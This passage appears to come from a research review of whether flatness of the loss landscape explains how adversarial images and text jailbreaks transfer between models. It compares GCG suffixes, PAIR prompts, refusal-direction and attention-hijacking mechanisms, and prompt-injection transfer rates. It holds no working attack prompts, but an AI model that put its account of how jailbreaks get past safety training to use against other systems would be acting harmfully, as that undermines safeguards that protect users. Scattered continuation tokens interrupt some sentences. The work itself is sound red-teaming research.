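| RAP | 25.4% | 5.4% |
| FEM | 30.0% | 2.4% |
| MEF | 30.1% | 18.1% |
| PGN | 34.5% | 15.1% |
| SIA | 45.1% | 29.4% |
| DRAP | 46.2% | 43.5% |

In the untargeted tests, PGN and DRAP are the only flatness-seeking methods in the table that do better than MI, and MEF does not. DRAP is Zheng and colleagues' own method, and it used 200 surrogate models while the others used five. SIA, which randomly transforms parts of the image during the attack and has no flatness objective, comes within about a point of DRAP. The targeted results are more favourable to flatness, since MEF and PGN succeed at least eight times as often as the basic attack, though FEM barely improves on it.

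The number of steps may explain part of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues limited MI to ten steps in the untargeted tests because its performance drops with more, but they ran PGN and MEF for 200. Both methods were designed for far fewer steps, and MEF uses momentum, like MI, so 200 steps may have harmed its results. Qiu and colleagues report that MEF ranks first among 22 gradient-based methods on TransferAttack, a public benchmark run by others. The ranking of these methods therefore depends heavily on the budget, the surrogates and the number of steps.

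Reported success rates for a single method can differ greatly between papers. Fan, Li and colleagues report in *Transferability Bound Theory* that their Theoretically Provable Attack (TPA) has an average success rate of 90% against transformers. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, TPA images crafted on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 only 23.6% of the time. The set-ups clearly differ in difficulty, because MI's success rate on a vision transformer is also about twice as high in Fan and colleagues' tests (43% against 20%).

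### Flatness, averaging or a stronger attack

An attack designed to find flat regions may not find them, and its images may transfer better for another reason. Qiu and colleagues measured the flatness that eleven attacks achieved, using 128 random shifts of up to 32/255 around each adversarial image. They calculated the average change in the loss and in its gradient, where lower values mean flatter surroundings. These are seven of the eleven results for ResNet-50, with transfer to Inception-v3. GNP is another method that penalises the gradient norm.

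| Method | Change in loss | Change in gradient | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPA | 2.71 | 0.18 | 60.5% |
| GNP | 50.49 | 0.53 | 69.8% |
| RAP | 15.98 | 0.45 | 70.2% |
| PGN | 2.93 | 0.37 | 86.3% |
| FEM | 12.20 | 0.55 | 89.4% |
| MEF, 10 steps | 2.20 | 0.26 | 90.6% |
| MEF, 20 steps | 2.34 | 0.10 | 95.1% |

Qiu and colleagues interpret their results as a strong correlation between flatness and transfer, but much of the relationship comes from one method, MEF. Across all pairs of the eleven attacks, the one with the smaller change in loss transferred better in 41 pairs and worse in 14. That is a correlation of 0.49 by the coefficient that Andriushchenko and colleagues used for trained networks, and it falls to 0.28 without the two versions of MEF. For changes in the gradient, the correlation is 0.25 with MEF and −0.08 without it. These samples are small, and the methods also differ in other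 ways.

TPA is the clearest exception. It is nearly as flat as MEF by the first measure but transfers worst of the eleven methods. With Inception-v3 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target, TPA is the flattest of the nine methods other than MEF and again transfers worst. Possibly it settles where the loss is flat but low. Qiu and colleagues found that its successive steps pointed in very similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.88, and concluded that methods based on averages can stop too early at mediocre points. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) likewise warns that an attack has to keep the loss high as well as flat. The margin matters here too, since an image with a loss of 60 can stay misclassified after a fall of 12, while one with a loss of 3 may not after a fall of 2.

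The two versions of MEF differ only in the number of steps, which helps separate flatness from attack strength. Going from 10 steps to 20 raised transfer from 90.6% to 95.1%, even though the loss around the image became slightly less flat. However, the gradient became flatter, so the comparison does not rule out flatness as a cause. In a separate test on seven difficult targets, increasing the number of steps from 5 to 20 raised success by 37.2%, while the same increase in the number of sampled neighbours raised it by 6.4%.

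When Qiu and colleagues used one to four steps of gradient descent to find the worst neighbour, more steps slowed the attack's convergence and reduced transfer. A rougher search, which reused gradients from the previous step, did better. If worst-case flatness were the main cause of transfer, a more accurate search should have improved transfer, though slow convergence could have hidden the benefit.

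Averaging gradients is harder to separate from flatness, because the two are mathematically linked. The gradient of FEM's average loss is the average of the gradients at the nearby images. For small random shifts, the average loss is about J(x) plus half the variance of the shifts times the trace of the Hessian, as in the earlier formula for average sharpness. The trace is negative at a peak of J and more negative at a sharper peak, which lowers the average. Maximising the average therefore favours peaks that are both high and flat. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) bases its objective on the same trace.

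Penalising the gradient also amounts to averaging. Let g(x) be the gradient of J and ĝ the same vector rescaled to length 1. In the simplest case, where the penalty applies only at the image itself, the direction that improves J − λ‖g‖ is g(x) − λHĝ. Fan and colleagues avoid computing the Hessian H by comparing gradients at two nearby points. If the second point lies a short distance k downhill, the same approximation gives

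g(x) − λHĝ ≈ (1 − λ/k) · g(x) + (λ/k) · g(x − kĝ).

When λ is no larger than k, this is a weighted average of two gradients. An attack that penalises slopes and one that averages nearby gradients can therefore take the same steps, so better transfer alone cannot show which description is right. A cleaner experiment would compare images that have equal loss on the source model, took equal computation to make, and differ only in flatness.

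### Two proofs that disagree about flatness

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* concedes that its link between flatness and transfer lacked a theoretical analysis. Fan and colleagues then derived a bound and concluded that flat adversarial images need not transfer better. Let D(x) be the loss on the target minus the loss on the source for an image x, and δ the perturbation. Their bound on the average of D(x + δ)² has three parts:

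- a model-difference term, which depends on how far the two models' losses and gradients differ on the original images
- a first-order term, proportional to ‖δ‖² times the squared gradient norm at the adversarial images
- a second-order term, proportional to ‖δ‖² times the sum of the absolute curvatures along each pixel direction there.

The proof assumes that the distribution of natural images has a bounded density with a bounded gradient, and that adversarial images are less likely to occur naturally than the originals. It also assumes that the attack achieves at least as high a loss on the source as on the target, and that the source is a ResNet-like network with ReLUs.

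Fan and colleagues equate flatness with the first-order term and point out that the second-order term can still be large. Their example is sin(x²), whose slope is zero at both x = 0 and x ≈ 1.25, but whose curvature has magnitude 2 at the first point and about 6.3 at the second. An attack based only on gradient size would score the two points equally. TPA therefore penalises the gradient norm at random points around the image, which should also keep the curvature low.

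Their disagreement with other researchers is partly about what sharpness means. If it means how fast the loss changes within a neighbourhood, both terms in the bound measure it, and a small slope at one point is not enough to make the bound small. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also argues that apparent flatness can mislead, and proposes a measure that combines two orders of information. But an upper bound cannot show that flatness is unhelpful, because the true gap can be much smaller. TPA's results on flatness and transfer are better evidence that flat images can transfer badly.

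Qiu and colleagues reply that Fan and colleagues reached the wrong conclusion because they considered only first-order flatness. This objection is strange, because Fan and colleagues' bound has a second-order term. Qiu and colleagues offer their own upper bound on the gap between the source and target losses. It sums, over all orders of derivative, the flatness of the source, the flatness of the target and the average difference between the models' derivatives. They conclude that flatness on the source is both necessary and sufficient for better transfer in practice.

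The bound does not support that conclusion, because it measures flatness around the original photograph. Its value is therefore the same for every perturbation of a given size, whether the adversarial image lies on a flat peak or a sharp one. A change of 16/255 in every colour value of a 299 × 299 image has a Euclidean length of about 32, whereas the paper's argument that higher-order terms fade quickly assumes a length far below 1. The bound multiplies the term of order n by the perturbation's length to the power n, divided by n!. At a length of 32, these weights grow until n is about 32 and then shrink.

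A simpler version of the argument can be centred on the adversarial image x. By the triangle inequality,

|J_T(x) − J_S(x)| ≤ average change in J_S nearby + average change in J_T nearby + average |J_T − J_S| nearby,

where S is the source and T the target. If both surfaces are flat, the models' disagreement at x is about the same as their disagreement around it. That disagreement may still be large, for instance if the target's loss has no peak there.

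### Risk, sharpness and the difference between models

Zheng and colleagues' bound keeps the difference between models as a separate term. They define risk as the expected loss from an attack's failure, on a scale from 0 to 1, and imagine that the surrogates and targets are samples from two distributions of models. In slightly simplified notation, the bound is

R_T(x) ≤ R_S(x) + [max R_S(x + u) − R_S(x)] + D/c₁ + c₂r + ε.

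- R_T(x) is the risk on the targets, which the attacker wants to keep low but cannot measure.
- R_S(x) is the average risk on the surrogates that the attacker has.
- The expression in brackets is the sharpness penalty, the largest rise in that risk within a small neighbourhood.
- D measures the difference between surrogates and targets. It considers only perturbed images whose risk on the surrogate distribution is at most r.
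- The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on how one measures D, and ε allows for having only a finite sample of surrogates.

In the simplest form of the bound, based on total variation, we can set c₁ to 1 and drop c₂r. D is then the largest gap, over all the images it covers, between average risk on the targets and on the surrogates. Suppose the surrogate risk is 0.05, the sharpness penalty is 0.20 and D is 0.70. Ignoring ε, the bound is their sum, 0.95. Cutting the sharpness penalty to 0.02 lowers the bound only to 0.77, which still allows the attack to fail on most targets.

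D can dominate because the proof does not require it to be small. It also includes the gap for the image under attack, so any part of the target risk that the other terms do not explain is in D by definition. An attacker without access to the targets cannot calculate D, so the bound is useful for how it divides the problem. In the earlier parabola, where a jailbreak's loss on a second model rises by ½kd², flatness means a lower curvature k, and choosing better surrogates reduces the distance d.

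The bound also assumes that the surrogates are independent samples from one distribution. For their experiments, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned five networks for 40 epochs each and saved the weights after every epoch, which gave 200 models. Successive versions of one network are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 200. At 95% confidence, ε is at least 0.14 with 200 independent surrogates and 0.76 with five, and it is infinite with one.

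Their attack, DRAP, looks for a peak that is flat on each of these surrogates. To see what each part contributes, they first removed the sharpness penalty, then removed each family of surrogates in turn and tested the attack on targets from that family.

| Targets | Full method | No sharpness penalty | No surrogates from that family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convnets | 80.2% | 77.7% | 47.8% |
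| Ordinary transformers and relatives | 42.6% | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| Adversarially trained convnets | 24.9% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
| Adversarially trained transformers and relatives | 20.2% | 20.0% | 16.6% |

The sharpness penalty raised the average success rate across all 31 targets from 43.6% to 46.1%. Combined with three other transfer methods, it added between 1.1 and 2.2 points. The gain was consistent but small next to the 32.5 points that the attack lost on ordinary convnets when the surrogates included none. On ordinary transformers, however, the gain from the penalty and the loss from excluding that family were almost equal. Removing half of a family's surrogates made little difference, so the large loss on convnets probably came from the lack of ordinary convnets rather than from having fewer surrogates.

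With five surrogates and no flatness objective, the basic attack averaged 22.2%. DRAP without its sharpness penalty averaged 43.6%, a gain of about nine tenths of full DRAP's improvement over the basic attack. Most of the improvement therefore came from the larger set of surrogates, momentum and the way the attack moved from one model to the next. Each part's share could depend on the order in which one adds them, but the sharpness penalty's gain is similar to the 3.2 points that RAP gained over the basic attack on the original five surrogates.

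### Flat images and flat surrogates

Flatness over images and flatness over weights are easy to confuse in this literature. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* defines a flat maximum by small changes in the model's parameters, although the methods it discusses, such as RAP and PGN, shift the image. At least three properties are involved:

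- The attack loss can be flat over images, with the surrogate's weights fixed. RAP, PGN, FEM and MEF look for this.
- The attack loss can be flat over the surrogate's weights, with the image fixed. The attack then keeps working on slightly different versions of the surrogate.
- The surrogate's training loss can be flat over its weights. This is a property of the network before any attack begins.

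DRAP's large set of surrogates partly serves the second aim, because an image that fools 40 successive versions of a network has a low attack loss across a stretch of weight space. Zheng and colleagues chose these versions because low-loss solutions tend to form connected valleys containing networks that make usefully different predictions. They found that transfer improved as they used more versions of each network, up to the maximum of 40. The small effect of the sharpness penalty is therefore an estimate for flatness over images only, and flatness over weights may contribute more.

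*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* connects weight space and image space by adjusting the surrogate's weights. It derives a relation between a smooth surrogate and flat maxima over images, and concludes that both contribute to transfer. The relation can be weak in practice. In the particle-physics networks of Rothen and colleagues, sharpness-aware minimisation flattened the loss over weights but barely changed its curvature over inputs.

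A smooth surrogate is also of little use if its gradient points in the wrong direction for the target. Suppose the losses of both models are exactly linear near an image, so neither has any curvature. A perturbation of length ε along the source's gradient raises the target's loss by

ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ,

where g_T is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If ε · ‖g_T‖ is 4, the loss rises by 2 when cos θ is 0.5 and by only 0.2 when it is 0.05. Transfer in this example depends on gradient similarity and on the size of the target's gradient, and flatness plays no part. Both theoretical bounds include a related quantity, in Fan and colleagues' model-difference term and in Qiu and colleagues' average difference between derivatives.

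Adversarially trained surrogates offer a rough test of whether smoothness is enough for transfer. Adversarial training usually makes a network's loss flatter over inputs, as it did in Rothen and colleagues' experiment. Zheng and colleagues removed the ordinary convnets from their surrogates, leaving two adversarially trained families and one ordinary transformer. Success on ordinary convnets still fell from about 80% to 48%. They also found that removing ordinary surrogates generally hardly affected transfer to adversarially trained targets, and vice versa. They conclude that the training method affects vulnerability more than the choice between convnets and transformers does.

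This result is also hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' argument that a surrogate only needs to make predictions similar to the target's on ordinary images, which would reduce the need for a similar architecture or training data. But ordinary transformers and convnets can classify the same photographs correctly and still respond differently to perturbations.

### What differs for text

The methods for images carry over only partly to prompts because text is discrete. RAP's worst case and FEM's average can still be taken over a list of edited or paraphrased prompts, but PGN's gradient norm describes embeddings that may not match any prompt. Two language models can also split the same string into different tokens, whereas image classifiers receive the same pixels, so a small edit for one language model may be a larger change for another.

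Text attacks also don't usually have a small perturbation budget. The image experiments start from a photograph that most models classify correctly and stay within 4/255 or 16/255 of it. Fan and colleagues' bound relies on this closeness, because its first- and second-order terms are multiplied by ‖δ‖². A jailbreak can add a whole story or a long string of symbols to a request, so it may end up far from any text on which the source and target models are known to behave alike. The difference between the models could then matter more than it does for images. The freedom to add text may also let an attacker increase the margin without finding a flatter region.

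A jailbreak needs a useful answer of many tokens, not just a label, so it resembles a targeted image attack more than an untargeted one. Most methods in Zheng and colleagues' comparison did worse on targeted attacks, even with four times the budget. They explain that the region for one chosen label is typically small and has to be shared by the source and target models. PGN and MEF made large gains over the basic attack in the targeted setting, which suggests that flatness might matter more there. But many different answers count as compliance, so a jailbreak's target region is less narrow than a single label's. Two models can also begin with the same compliant opening, after which one gives the requested answer and the other refuses a sentence later.

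## Whether sharpness explains jailbreak transfer between language models

Claim 2 predicts that flatter text jailbreaks succeed on more models. Researchers have measured how often text jailbreaks transfer, and several have studied the models' internals to find out why, but they have rarely measured sharpness in the same experiments. They have also found that optimised prompts do not always transfer worse than written ones, so the hypothesis has less to explain than one might expect.

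### How widely suffixes transfer

In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on small open models and reported that the suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models. This encouraged the belief that a suffix made on one model would work on almost any other. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested that belief on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They repeated the search on three of the groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used, made three suffixes for each group, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers to 25 requests. They had optimised the suffixes on the same 25 requests, so the experiment tested transfer to new models but not to new requests.

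Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase in harmful answers was zero. These three are among the study's six preference-tuned models, which were trained on comparisons between answers. Models fine-tuned only on example answers were generally easier to jailbreak, with exceptions such as OpenChat-3.5-7B.

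Meade and colleagues tried nine combinations with preference-tuned models as sources, and none produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes failed to transfer between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat in either direction. But suffixes made on the 13B model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points, so they had little success to transfer, whatever their sharpness.

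Sharpness on the source model also cannot explain why a suffix transfers to one target but not another, because it is the same whichever target the suffix is tried on. For example, suffixes that worked on Guanaco-7B failed on Gemma-7B. At most, sharpness could explain why some suffixes transfer to a given target and others don't.

Meade and colleagues consider their results compatible with the 2023 experiments. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They used a more varied set of requests and judged the responses with Llama Guard, which is stricter than a list of refusal phrases. They also kept the suffix with the lowest attack loss in each run, which may fit the source model too closely.

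### Written prompts against suffixes

Chao and colleagues compared how well PAIR prompts and GCG suffixes developed against Vicuna transfer to other models. They counted only prompts that had jailbroken Vicuna and used Llama Guard to judge the answers.

| Target | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 4% |
| Gemini Pro | 25% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 1% | 0% |
| Claude 1 | 1% | 0% |
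| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% |

PAIR's advantage comes from two targets, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5, and neither method worked on the other three. PAIR had jailbroken Vicuna on 88 of 100 requests and GCG on only 56, so the columns cover different requests. If the requests on which only PAIR succeeded were harder, its advantage is larger than the table shows.

The same study includes human-written jailbreaks, though not in the transfer test. Ten popular templates worked on average for 20% of requests to GPT-3.5, 3% to GPT-4 and 17% to Gemini Pro. The suffixes from Vicuna covered about 32 of the 100 requests on GPT-3.5, 2 on GPT-4 and 2 on Gemini Pro. Human templates therefore did worse than transferred suffixes on GPT-3.5 and better on Gemini Pro. The templates were public, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them, which would lower their success rates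 for reasons unrelated to the loss landscape.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, by Lin, Li, Han and Liu, reports a second comparison, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source model and 520 requests. The success rates come from checking responses for refusal phrases, and GPT-3.5 rated harmfulness from 1 (lowest) to 5.

| Target | GCG success | PAIR success | GCG harmfulness | PAIR harmfulness |
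|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.4% | 56.2% | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 79.6% | 3.23 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% | 1.53 | 1.77 |

PAIR's lead is large if every non-refusal counts as a success, but much smaller on the harmfulness scale. Many of PAIR's transferred prompts seem to produce answers that are neither refusals nor very harmful. On Vicuna, GCG led on both measures.

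*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) shows how much measured transfer can depend on what counts as success. The study evolved attacks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models and replayed them on the others. The attacks got harmful answers in 12% to 34% of attempts on the generation they were made for, but in only 1% to 8% on other generations. Non-refusals were far more common, occurring in about half of the attempts on Gemma 1, for example. An earlier version of the paper had reported those non-refusal rates as transfer success. A correlation between sharpness and transfer could likewise depend on whether a study counts harmful answers or non-refusals.

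Both kinds of prompt can transfer well. *SoK* (2026), which compares many attacks, found the highest average transfer rate, about 43%, for an attack that exploits models' tendency to continue from a compliant opening. Two methods that rewrite requests in readable language, PAP and ReNeLLM, also transferred well.

The models attacked in the studies by Meade and colleagues and Chao and colleagues date from 2023 and early 2024. For newer models, some of the best evidence comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), GCG suffixes made on Qwen3-4B succeeded 24% to 30% of the time on the much larger Qwen3-235B, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for suffixes designed to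 work across tasks. Prompt injection has a different goal from jailbreaking, but these results suggest that GCG suffixes still transfer poorly between model families.

### The push away from refusal

Five studies propose and test rival explanations for why some prompts work beyond the setting they were made in. None reports a measure of sharpness among its main results, so they don't compare these explanations with claim 2.

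The largest is *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues. It builds on the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations along which harmful and harmless prompts differ. To find it, the researchers subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Let r be this direction, a(p) the activation after a request p, and a(p + s) the activation once a suffix s follows it. The suffix push is

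push = a(p)·r − a(p + s)·r.

A large push means the suffix moves the activation a long way from refusal. The researchers also measured how far the activation moves at right angles to r, and how strongly the request alone points along r.

For each of four models, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 pairs of suffix and request per model. A push larger by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 on Llama 3.2 1B, 13 on Qwen2.5 3B, 18 on Vicuna 13B and 35 on Llama 2 7B. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained at most 5% of the variation.

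Nearly all of this concerns transfer between requests on one model. The study tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, with 9,900 pairs in each direction. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, each standard deviation increase in push was again associated with higher odds of success, by a factor of 3.8 after adjusting for the other factors. In the opposite direction, too few suffixes worked for any factor to be statistically significant.

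Within a model, the push is measured just before the model starts to answer, on the same request and suffix whose success it predicts. It is therefore close to a direct measure of the margin, so a strong correlation with success is unsurprising. That correlation does not explain why the same suffix produces a large push on one model and a small one on another.

Ball and colleagues also modified the search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push. Success on tested requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, but favouring the push more strongly reduced it to about 1%. This is evidence that the push contributes to success, though the effect was modest. The same collection of suffixes would suit a test of claim 2, because one method produced all of them for the same requests. Researchers could measure the sharpness around each suffix and check whether it predicts transfer between models in a regression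 that includes the push.

### Strong prompts and similar models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied transfer between models directly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 requests, gave all 10,329 resulting prompts to 20 open models, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from each model. A judge scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). A prompt's strength on a model is the average score of its ten answers, and the prompt counts as a success on a target model if its best score there is at least 0.5.

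To compare two models, they fed both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded an internal activation for each. Within each model, they found every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, the other prompts with the closest activations. Similarity is the number of neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either. This measure does not change if one model's activations are all ten times as large, so it avoids the scaling problem that affects gradient norms.

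They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target model. Their statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 means no predictive value. Source strength predicted success well for all the most similar pairs of models. It also did so for some dissimilar pairs, and the relationship between similarity and predictive value was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

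In the earlier parabola, a jailbreak survives a change of model if ½kd² is smaller than its margin. Strength roughly measures the margin, and dissimilarity is a rough proxy for the distance d. Angell and colleagues could therefore predict much about transfer without the curvature k. Whether k would improve the prediction is an open question.

They also made models more similar and checked whether transfer improved. They trained a student model on a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, together with refusals the student had written. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the target, whether they came from the fixed set of prompts or used suffixes newly optimised on the student.

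This is the best evidence that similarity causes transfer, but selection could also contribute. The training included thousands of refusals, which may have made the student harder to jailbreak. Only unusually strong prompts would then pass the strength threshold, and those might work better on any target. A control student trained on the same refusals but a different model's harmless answers would separate the two effects.

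Similarity between models may also explain why, in Chao and colleagues' results, GCG suffixes from Vicuna worked 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 4% on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Vicuna's developers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it may resemble GPT-3.5.

Even models with the same architecture and training data differ in which jailbreaks work on them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) took the 10% of prompts to which one model was most vulnerable and tested them on another such model, which was on average 93% as vulnerable to them. But when the study removed the general effects of each template and each requested behaviour, the average agreement between these models fell to 0.42. The strongest prompts therefore transferred almost fully, while chance differences in training affected which combinations of template and behaviour worked.

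### Suffixes that work on many requests

Two studies examine why some suffixes are universal, meaning that they work on many requests to one model rather than on many models.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. They traced the effect to attention, the step in which a transformer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they stopped the last tokens of the chat template from receiving information from the suffix, the jailbreak almost always failed.

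They measured how much of the information reaching the final template token came from the suffix. Let Y be the total output of the attention layer at that token and Y_s the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

D = (Y_s · Y) / ‖Y‖².

The contributions of all tokens add up to 1. Across 350 suffixes, dominance in one of the model's later layers had a rank correlation of 0.55 with universality. The relationship also held among only the attempts that the model refused, so dominance is more than a by-product of success. Reducing the strongest attention contributions from the user's text cut GCG's success rate on Gemma 2 from 60% to 9% and lowered scores on two tests of ordinary ability by about two points or less.

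GCG suffixes were at least 1.5 times as dominant as other kinds of suffix, including a handcrafted jailbreak, so a jailbreak does not need high dominance to work. High dominance could even make a suffix transfer less well if it depends on details of how the source model directs its attention, but Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test transfer to other models.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Unleashing the Unseen* that suffixes act as meaningful features that models have learned, such as an answering style. Using only harmless examples, they optimised one suffix to make a model answer in numbered points and another to make it answer in verse. On Llama 2 7B, each suffix imposed its style on about 87% of harmless requests, but the numbered-point suffix jailbroke 68% of harmful requests and the verse suffix jailbroke none. When they optimised new suffixes on Mistral 7B, the jailbreak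 rates were 88% for numbered points and 67% for verse.

If different models learn similar features from similar text, a suffix that triggers one of those features could transfer even from a sharp region. This is only a possibility, because the paper uses "transferability" to mean working across prompts rather than across models. The model's resistance also matters, since a verse style in the suffix was harmless on Llama 2 but enough to overcome Mistral's refusals.

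### How the source reads the request

Lin, Li, Han and Liu attribute poor transfer to overfitting, the explanation closest to the idea behind claim 2. They removed each part of a prompt in turn and measured how much this changed the model's prediction about the prompt's intent. They call each part's share of the total change its perceived importance.

In one example on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a GCG suffix received 63% of the importance and drew attention away from the words that made the request harmful. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the suffix's share fell to 35% and the attack failed. A PAIR prompt for the same request also failed on the 13B model, and its share fell from 67% to 43%. Across 520 requests, the total change in importance between the two models was larger for GCG than for PAIR, although PAIR adds far more text.

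Lin, Li and colleagues also swapped parts of each attack and tested it again on the source model. When they swapped the two halves of the GCG suffix, its importance fell from 63% to 40%. When they swapped the text before and after the request in the PAIR prompt, that text's importance fell from 67% to 49%. They conclude that both attacks depend on the source model's parameters and on the order of the tokens.

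Like a test of sharpness, this changes the input and records the effect, but it makes one large change by swapping halves instead of sampling small changes, and it measures importance instead of the attack loss. Word order matters for most text, including harmless questions, so the effect alone does not show that an attack has overfitted. The falls for GCG and PAIR in the example were also similar, so they do not explain why PAIR prompts got past refusals on Llama-2-13B-Chat 40 times as often as GCG prompts.

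### A jailbreak on a plane

A simple model shows how fragility could predict transfer without any difference in curvature. The model and its numbers are this reference's own illustration. Let a prompt's score be the amount by which it clears the refusal boundary, so that a model complies whenever the score is positive. On the source, the score is the margin m. Switching to another model adds a random amount from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The jailbreak then transfers with probability

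P(transfer) = Φ(m),

where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below m.

Now suppose that the score on the source is a linear function of the prompt's embedding x, so that s(x) = w·x + b. Its surface is a tilted plane, with zero curvature and the same slope everywhere. A random edit that shifts each coordinate independently by a normal amount with standard deviation σ changes the score by a normal amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The jailbreak survives with probability

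P(survival) = Φ(m / (σ‖w‖)).

In the table, ‖w‖ is 1 and σ is 0.5. The last column gives the slope of the loss log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the same score. Like the attack loss, this loss falls towards zero as the attack gets stronger.

| Margin m | Transfer | Survival under edits | Curvature of score | Slope of loss (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.27 |
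| 2 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | 0 | 0.12 |

The prompts that survive edits are the ones that transfer, although all three prompts lie on the same plane. Measuring the gradient of the loss would also show that flatter prompts transfer better. Both relationships come from the margin. SmoothLLM's results therefore cannot show that flatness helps transfer, even if the fragile suffixes are also the ones that transfer badly.

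A less similar target adds more noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the three transfer probabilities become 0.53, 0.63 and 0.75. The margin on the source then predicts less about the target, which fits what Angell and colleagues found for similar and dissimilar models.

Targets also differ in how firmly they refuse. If the target's boundary is higher than the source's by h, the transfer probability becomes Φ(m − h). With m = 1 and h = 2, it is 0.16. For transfer from the firmer model to the weaker one, h is −2 and the probability is over 0.99. This would explain why, in Ball and colleagues' experiments, suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 more often than the other way around.

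*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a more extreme asymmetry from a prompt-injection competition. On every other model tested, 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The sharpness of each attack on its source model might have contributed, but differences in the models' resistance alone can produce this pattern.

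The simple model does not account for overfitting in optimised prompts. A search selects prompts that score well on the source, and part of that score may come from the source's quirks. Suppose a written prompt and an optimised suffix both have a margin of 2. For the written prompt, 1.5 of this comes from something all models share and 0.5 from the source's quirks. For the suffix, the shares are reversed. If a new model's quirks instead contribute a standard normal amount to the margin, the written prompt transfers with probability Φ(1.5) = 0.93 and the suffix with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69. Both prompts can still lie on the same plane, so evidence of overfitting does not establish sharpness. Matching prompts by margin also does not rule out overfitting as a cause of differences in transfer.

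### A strong correlation between two families

These eight made-up prompts, two in each row, show how pooling written and optimised prompts can produce a strong correlation between flatness and transfer even if the two are unrelated within each group. A higher flatness score means the loss landscape around the prompt is flatter.

| Family | Flatness score | Transfer of first prompt | Transfer of second prompt |
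|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Optimised | 2 | 10% | 20% |
| Written | 5 | 60% | 70% |
| Written | 6 | 60% | 70% |

The correlation between flatness and transfer rate is 0.95 across all eight prompts but zero within each family, where the average transfer rate is the same at both levels of flatness. The written prompts might transfer better because they are readable or because they depend less on the source model's quirks. If so, making a suffix flatter would not improve its transfer.

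Adding more prompts from the same two families would make the pooled correlation more precise but would not fix this problem, because comparing two families gives only two data points. The existing evidence that GCG suffixes are more fragile than PAIR prompts and transfer worse to some models is a two-family comparison of this kind.

### The nearest measurements

No published study appears to correlate sharpness with transfer across text jailbreaks, either within one attack method or across several. The closest evidence comes from optimised images and from a comparison of two ways to search for text prompts.

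In *FORCE*, Lin and colleagues link the steep loss around an optimised image to its poor transfer, and test a method designed to find flatter regions. It looks for images whose neighbours also succeed while their internal features differ, especially in the model's early layers. It also reduces the influence of fine detail. On three models that combine a language model with a separate image encoder, these were the success rates on two sets of requests:

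| Target | MaliciousInstruct, basic attack | MaliciousInstruct, FORCE | AdvBench, basic attack | AdvBench, FORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 61% | 69% | 35% | 44% |
| InstructBLIP | 84% | 92% | 26% | 28% |
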